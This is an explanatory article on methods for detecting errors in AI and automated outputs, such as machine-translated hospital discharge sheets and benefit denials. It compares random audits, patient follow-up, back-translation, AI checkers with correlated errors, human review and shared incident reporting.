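Escalation and appeal let affected people act on what they know. An independent check lets the institution, which already has the authority to correct errors, find them itself. A hospital that pays a translator to read its Armenian discharge sheets no longer depends on patients to report mistranslations such as "anti-tank missile."

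| Method | Errors it finds | Errors it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit by qualified people | Any the auditors can recognize, including those nobody complained about | Rare errors, and errors in groups the sample barely covers | Hours of skilled work |
| Follow-up with affected people | Facts missing from the file, and instructions people misunderstood | Errors affecting people who don't answer | Staff time, and a burden on the people contacted |
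| A second interpreter reviewing recordings | Changes of meaning in either direction, even plausible ones | Gestures, and anything said off the recording | Interpreters' time and patients' privacy |
| Back-translation | Many changed or missing words | Errors that disappear on the way back | Almost nothing, plus a reader's time |
| AI checking AI | Many slips, across every output | Errors that both systems make | Little money, but staff must sort out false alarms |

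### Random audits

US states have audited their own denials of unemployment insurance for more than 20 years. Each week, they draw random samples of denied claims in three groups, according to the US Department of Labor. "Monetary" denials concern a person's past earnings, "separation" denials concern why they left their job, and "nonseparation" denials concern conditions they must keep meeting, such as being available for work. The department's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains that investigators then reconstruct each case from facts they have verified. They audit paid claims in the same way. NELP, a workers' rights group, notes in *Workers Denied* (2025) that states must take part.

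In the first national results, from 2003, 14.7 percent of monetary denials, 7.6 percent of separation denials and 11.8 percent of nonseparation denials were wrong, according to NELP (2015). Excluding errors that workers or agencies had already tried to correct, the rates were still 9.4, 5.7 and 9.2 percent. Appeals and other corrections had therefore dealt with only about a fifth to a third of the wrong denials. These figures are old, but they show how many unappealed denials were wrong, which appeal statistics for private Medicare plans cannot show.

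Britain's Department for Work and Pensions audits benefit payments by sampling claims. Its *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025* reports a sample of about 12,900 claims, or 0.05 percent of the total. That is enough for a good national estimate of fraud and error, because precision depends mainly on the number of claims checked, not their share of the total. In May 2026, a minister put overpayments caused by official error at 0.4 percent of spending, and underpayments also at 0.4 percent, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

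A sample that size can still miss a serious fault. If a software bug affected one claim in 10,000, it would turn up about once among the 12,900, and the auditors might take it for a clerical slip even though about 2,600 people would have the same error.

Finding no errors in a sample doesn't prove that there are none. Suppose translators check 300 randomly chosen discharge sheets and every one is correct. If 1 percent of the hospital's sheets were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The hospital can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 1 percent. The 3/n rule approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of sheets checked, so 600 correct sheets would lower it to 0.5 percent. A hospital that issues 50,000 sheets a year could find no errors in a sample of 300 and still send out nearly 500 wrong ones.

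The limit also applies only to the sheets as a whole. If six of the 300 were in Armenian, the result would be compatible with an error rate of up to 39 percent in Armenian. (The shortcut doesn't work for so few sheets, so this figure comes from the full calculation.) To estimate the Armenian error rate, a hospital has to draw a separate Armenian sample. Interpreters at Children's Hospital Los Angeles take 5 to 10 minutes to correct an AI draft, and at that speed 300 sheets would take 25 to 50 hours. For a language with only 40 sheets a year, the hospital could check them all.

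### Asking the people affected

Auditors who only reread the file will miss whatever it leaves out, such as the physiotherapy that a doctor's note omitted. DWP's auditors catch some of these omissions by contacting claimants and asking for evidence such as tenancy agreements.

Follow-up can also reveal errors that the affected person hasn't noticed. Suppose a nurse, with a qualified interpreter on the line, phones a patient the day after discharge and asks what they are doing about the kidney medicine. The patient says they are still taking it, as the translated sheet told them to. The nurse has the English version, which says to stop, so she knows something is wrong. She would still need someone to read the translated sheet, because the patient may have misread a correct translation.

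The people hardest to reach may have the most errors. If 60 of 300 patients don't answer, perhaps because they are back in hospital, the answers from the other 240 could understate the error rate.

An audit can also hurt the people it contacts. WorkForce West Virginia's *Claim Audit* warns that someone who doesn't respond fully to an unemployment audit can have their benefits interrupted. The agency needs answers to detect fraud, but an eligible person who misses the letter could lose money. If an audit is meant only to measure the agency's own mistakes, the agency could make answering voluntary and accept a less complete sample.

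### Recordings and privacy

A live conversation leaves nothing to audit unless someone records it. With a recording of both the original speech and the translation, a second interpreter can catch errors that neither speaker could have noticed, such as a question about drug allergies that the software translated as one about food allergies.

Listening once to 300 ten-minute conversations would cost about $2,100 to $3,200 at the telephone and video prices that Singh and colleagues estimate. Careful checking takes longer because the reviewer has to pause and replay. The review also has to happen soon after the conversation to help the patient, who may start taking the wrong medicine that evening.

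Privacy limits how much a hospital can record. A recording of a consultation contains a diagnosis and a recognizable voice, and California, for example, generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded. The hospital has to ask for consent in the patient's language, without using the software it is testing. Patients also need to know that refusing won't affect their care.

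People who refuse to have their conversations audited are unlikely to be typical. Someone describing violence at home, or worried about their immigration status, has more reason to refuse, and a mistranslation could do them particular harm. An audit of the remaining conversations might therefore underestimate the danger of mistranslation.

A hospital could reduce the intrusion by recording only a random sample and deleting each recording after review. If a patient refuses a recording but accepts a listener, a second interpreter could join live and keep only a count of the errors. For the most sensitive subjects, the hospital could test the software with actors instead, although actors will probably speak more clearly than frightened patients.

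### Back-translation

Back-translation turns a translated text back into the original language, so that someone who can't read the translation can compare the result with the original. But an error can disappear in the second translation. Suppose a program translates "hold the kidney medicine", meaning to stop taking it for now, with a verb that means to hold something in the hand. Translated back, the sentence may read "hold the kidney medicine" and look correct.

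Even so, back-translation can help people catch dangerous errors. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023), 65 physicians who knew no Chinese decided whether to give patients 28 sentences translated by Google Translate. Some saw a back-translation and others saw an automatic quality rating. Ninety-seven percent of the physicians with a back-translation rejected a potentially life-threatening mistranslation of an instruction about epilepsy drugs, compared with 80 percent of those with a rating. For an instruction about two antibiotics, the figures were 94 and 53 percent.

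But only 31 percent of the back-translation group made the right decision about a sentence telling patients to avoid ibuprofen and similar painkillers. Back-translation also didn't improve physicians' overall score, which gave more weight to confident answers. The ratings did improve it, mainly by helping physicians recognize good translations. The researchers deliberately included many error-prone sentences, so the results don't show how often either method would fail in an ordinary clinic.

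How the comparison is presented also matters. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers with little Spanish to judge 20 translations of COVID-19 advice, half of them unsafe to share. Back-translations improved their decisions. A table of questions about the text, with answers from the original beside those from the back-translation, worked best. AI-written explanations also helped overall, but they more often led people to abandon a correct decision.

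Training a back-translator on an organization's own documents can make it worse at revealing errors. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, trained a small language model on ten of a manufacturer's farm machinery manuals, then planted 5,332 errors in translations of two others. One error changed a service interval from 30 hours to 300. Before the training, 81 percent of the planted errors were visible in the back-translation, compared with 65 percent afterwards. For errors that weakened "must" to "should" or "may", the share fell from 94 to 30 percent.

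The model had apparently learned what the manufacturer's manuals normally said and restored it. Standard measures of translation quality also rose, so the manufacturer would have thought the check had improved. Discharge sheets also reuse many standard phrases, so a hospital that trained a back-translator on its own sheets might have the same problem, although Oksanen tested only manuals.

Back-translation can also help decide which texts a human should review. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used it to rank English translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. Reviewing the most suspicious 20 percent would have caught 67 percent of the major errors. A simpler score, based partly on how unusual the source text was, would have caught 71 percent and needed fewer calls to an AI model.

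### AI checking AI

AI can check every output cheaply, but the checker may have the same weaknesses as the system it checks. Suppose a translation program makes 100 errors and an AI checker misses 20 percent of errors in general. If the checker shares none of the program's weaknesses, 20 errors get through.

Now suppose that half the errors come from a weakness the checker shares, such as reading "hold" as "keep". The checker misses all 50 of those and 20 percent of the other 50, which is 10, so 60 of the 100 get through. A second checker with the same weakness might catch 8 of those 10, leaving 52. The total could never fall below 50, however many such checkers the hospital added.

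A shared weakness also makes a clean audit less reassuring. If a checker that misses 60 percent of errors finds none in 300 sheets, the hospital can conclude only that the true error rate is probably below 2.5 percent. If the checker caught every error, the same result would suggest a rate below 1 percent.

AI systems do share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied AI judges, which are language models that choose the better of two answers. They made ten judges from five freely available models, each with two sets of instructions. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. To convert this into a number of independent judges, they divided the number of judges by 1 plus the correlation times the number of other judges:

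10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

The ten judges therefore provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would have. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were far more accurate, at 91 to 93 percent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges, so a hospital that sees all three agree has only a little more evidence than it would get from one.

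A checker bought from a different company may still make the same errors as the system it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors. In Hossain's test, however, leading models from different companies were about as correlated with each other as three Google models were. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which give a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text, and found that the two kinds tended to be wrong on the same cases. Some of that overlap may come from cases on which human raters also disagreed.

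Hossain and colleagues found that adding weaker models to a group of leading ones gave more independent evidence, but not always better answers. On one of two test sets, the mixed group's majority vote was right 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the three leading models. On the other, the three leading models did slightly better, at 93.3 percent against 91.5. An independent checker is only useful if it is also good at the task. None of these three studies tested translations, so a hospital would have to measure the overlap itself.

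Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* reports that Christian Catalini and co-authors call using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut". Such checks can still help decide what people should look at. Oksanen trained a second copy of his small model to compare each translation directly with the English. It caught 91 percent of the planted errors, up from 19 percent before training. It was weaker on errors in units of measurement (62 percent), but a simple program that compared numbers and units caught those errors.

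The trained checker also flagged 3.4 percent of ordinary translations, and most of the Finnish alerts Oksanen sampled were false. If 100 of 10,000 sentences were wrong, a checker with those rates would flag about 430 sentences, including 91 of the real errors. A translator could review those much faster than all 10,000. The hospital would also need to check a random sample of the unflagged sentences, because the other nine errors would be among them, and real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones.

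### Why a human reviewer may not be independent

Adding a person doesn't necessarily make a check independent. A doctor who can't read Armenian adds nothing by signing an Armenian sheet, and an insurer's clinician who reads the same file as the software will miss the same facts.

A reviewer with the right knowledge may still lack time to check the machine's output, or have good reasons to agree with it. *Clinician in the loop*, a critique in the BMJ (Toro-Tobon, 2026), gives the example of a doctor who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and thinks it is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who overrules it has to write a justification and reassure the patient, and could be liable if the lump turns out to be cancer. Agreeing with the tool is easier and safer for the doctor,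 even when the doctor's own judgment is probably right.

The critique argues that this kind of review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, who already have too little time and attention. AHRQ also warns that people rely too much on automation under time pressure. According to HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), a Lancet viewpoint from June 2026 goes further, arguing that human review often becomes cursory approval.

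Government policies that call for human oversight of algorithms have the same weakness. Green (2021) examined 41 of them. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do the job these policies give them. The policies can make a faulty algorithm look safe, while its vendor and the agency blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

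Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies show that it is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned human oversight. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This process would take time and might delay a useful system. Human review is still the default safeguard in American public-sector policy, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

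Some doctors question human review for a different reason. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that AI alone can outperform people using the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks. In such cases, a reviewer who changes the answer may make it worse. But these tests supply the relevant facts, which may be missing in a hospital or benefits office. A reviewer can phone the patient and learn facts that even a better model could not get from the same file.

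According to a commentary described in Duke Health's *Comment*, reviewers need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Those conditions are sensible, but a clinician could have all four and still be reading an incomplete file. Institutions should also ask what information the reviewer has that was unavailable to the system.

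An institution can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some, as Oksanen did. Suppose an agency adds 50 files with known mistakes to the reviewers' queue and removes them before anyone acts on them. If the reviewers catch 20, they are missing 60 percent of that kind of error. The agency could then give some reviewers more time, or have them decide before they see the software's answer, and see whether they catch more.

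### Sharing reports between hospitals

ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, has collected reports of problems with medical technology since the early 1970s. In August 2026, it extended its reporting network to AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The service is free and confidential. ECRI says its experts investigate each report, reply to the sender, and warn manufacturers, health providers and regulators if they find a hazard.

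A shared network can reveal patterns that one hospital would miss. If an AI scribe leaves out the same kind of allergy once in each of 30 hospitals, each may treat it as an isolated mistake, while ECRI would have 30 similar reports. But the network depends on someone noticing the error and reporting it. ECRI also can't calculate an error rate, because it doesn't know how many notes the scribe wrote correctly.

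ECRI's survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance, suggests that many errors will never be reported to ECRI. Over the past year, 31 percent had encountered an AI output they thought was wrong or misleading, 34 percent had not, and 35 percent weren't sure. The sample is small, but the share who weren't sure is worrying. Problems with older technology often went unreported too. *Medical Devices*, an archived account of American reporting rules, cites a 1986 government study in which hospitals reported fewer than 1 percent of device problems to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and serious problems were even less likely to be reported.

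Patients can probably report to ECRI, but the new scheme isn't designed for them. The announcement invites reports from health providers and clinicians. ECRI's online form, *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*, mentions helping "the entire healthcare community" and doesn't exclude patients. An older APSF article, *The Role of ECRI in Medical Device Incidents*, says ECRI strongly encouraged patients to report device problems. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* says patients can also report to the FDA, but that system covers medical products, and a general translation app usually isn't one.

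A patient who reads only Burmese would also struggle with an English form, and may not know which program the hospital used. ECRI could accept short reports in many languages and ask the hospital for the technical details. Patients could then report errors that their own hospital had ignored, though ECRI could only warn the hospital, not correct the patient's record.

### Publishing how well a system is verified

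Hospitals and agencies could also publish how they check a system. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard called Verification Coverage, which developers and regulators would report beside a system's test scores. It has six parts, each of which is either adequately in place or not, so it isn't a single percentage of verified outputs, as the name might suggest. The table applies the six parts to an AI interpreter at an invented hospital.

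| Part | What it asks | The hospital's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use is within the approved purpose? | Adequate: 95% of sessions are routine follow-up visits, as approved |
| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs? | Missing: the hospital keeps no recordings and has no live reviewer |
| Monitoring | Is there a sound plan for detecting failures after launch? | Missing: the hospital counts only completed sessions |
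| Accountability | Is a named party responsible? | Adequate: the hospital is |
| Contestability | Can patients get reasons and appeal? | Adequate: they can, and the hospital publishes its response times |
| Revocation | Has the hospital decided when it would withdraw the system? | Adequate: it has set limits and named who decides |

Konrad and colleagues apply a weakest-link rule, so this interpreter would fail despite having four of the six parts. An average would hide that nobody could tell whether its translations were right. The rule would be hard to meet. They cite a review in which only 9 percent of FDA-approved AI medical devices had a study planned to monitor them after release.

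The proposal's weakness is that a poor check might count as adequate. A hospital could report that an AI model checks every translation and not know that the model misses 60 percent of the errors. Konrad and colleagues want independent assessors and evidence of the checkers' accuracy. These would help, but a yes-or-no answer still leaves out a lot.

For each language, hospitals could publish how many outputs they checked, how many contained errors, who checked them and how many planted errors the checkers missed. A Burmese-speaking patient deciding whether to wait 40 minutes for a human interpreter could use this information if the hospital also published it in Burmese.
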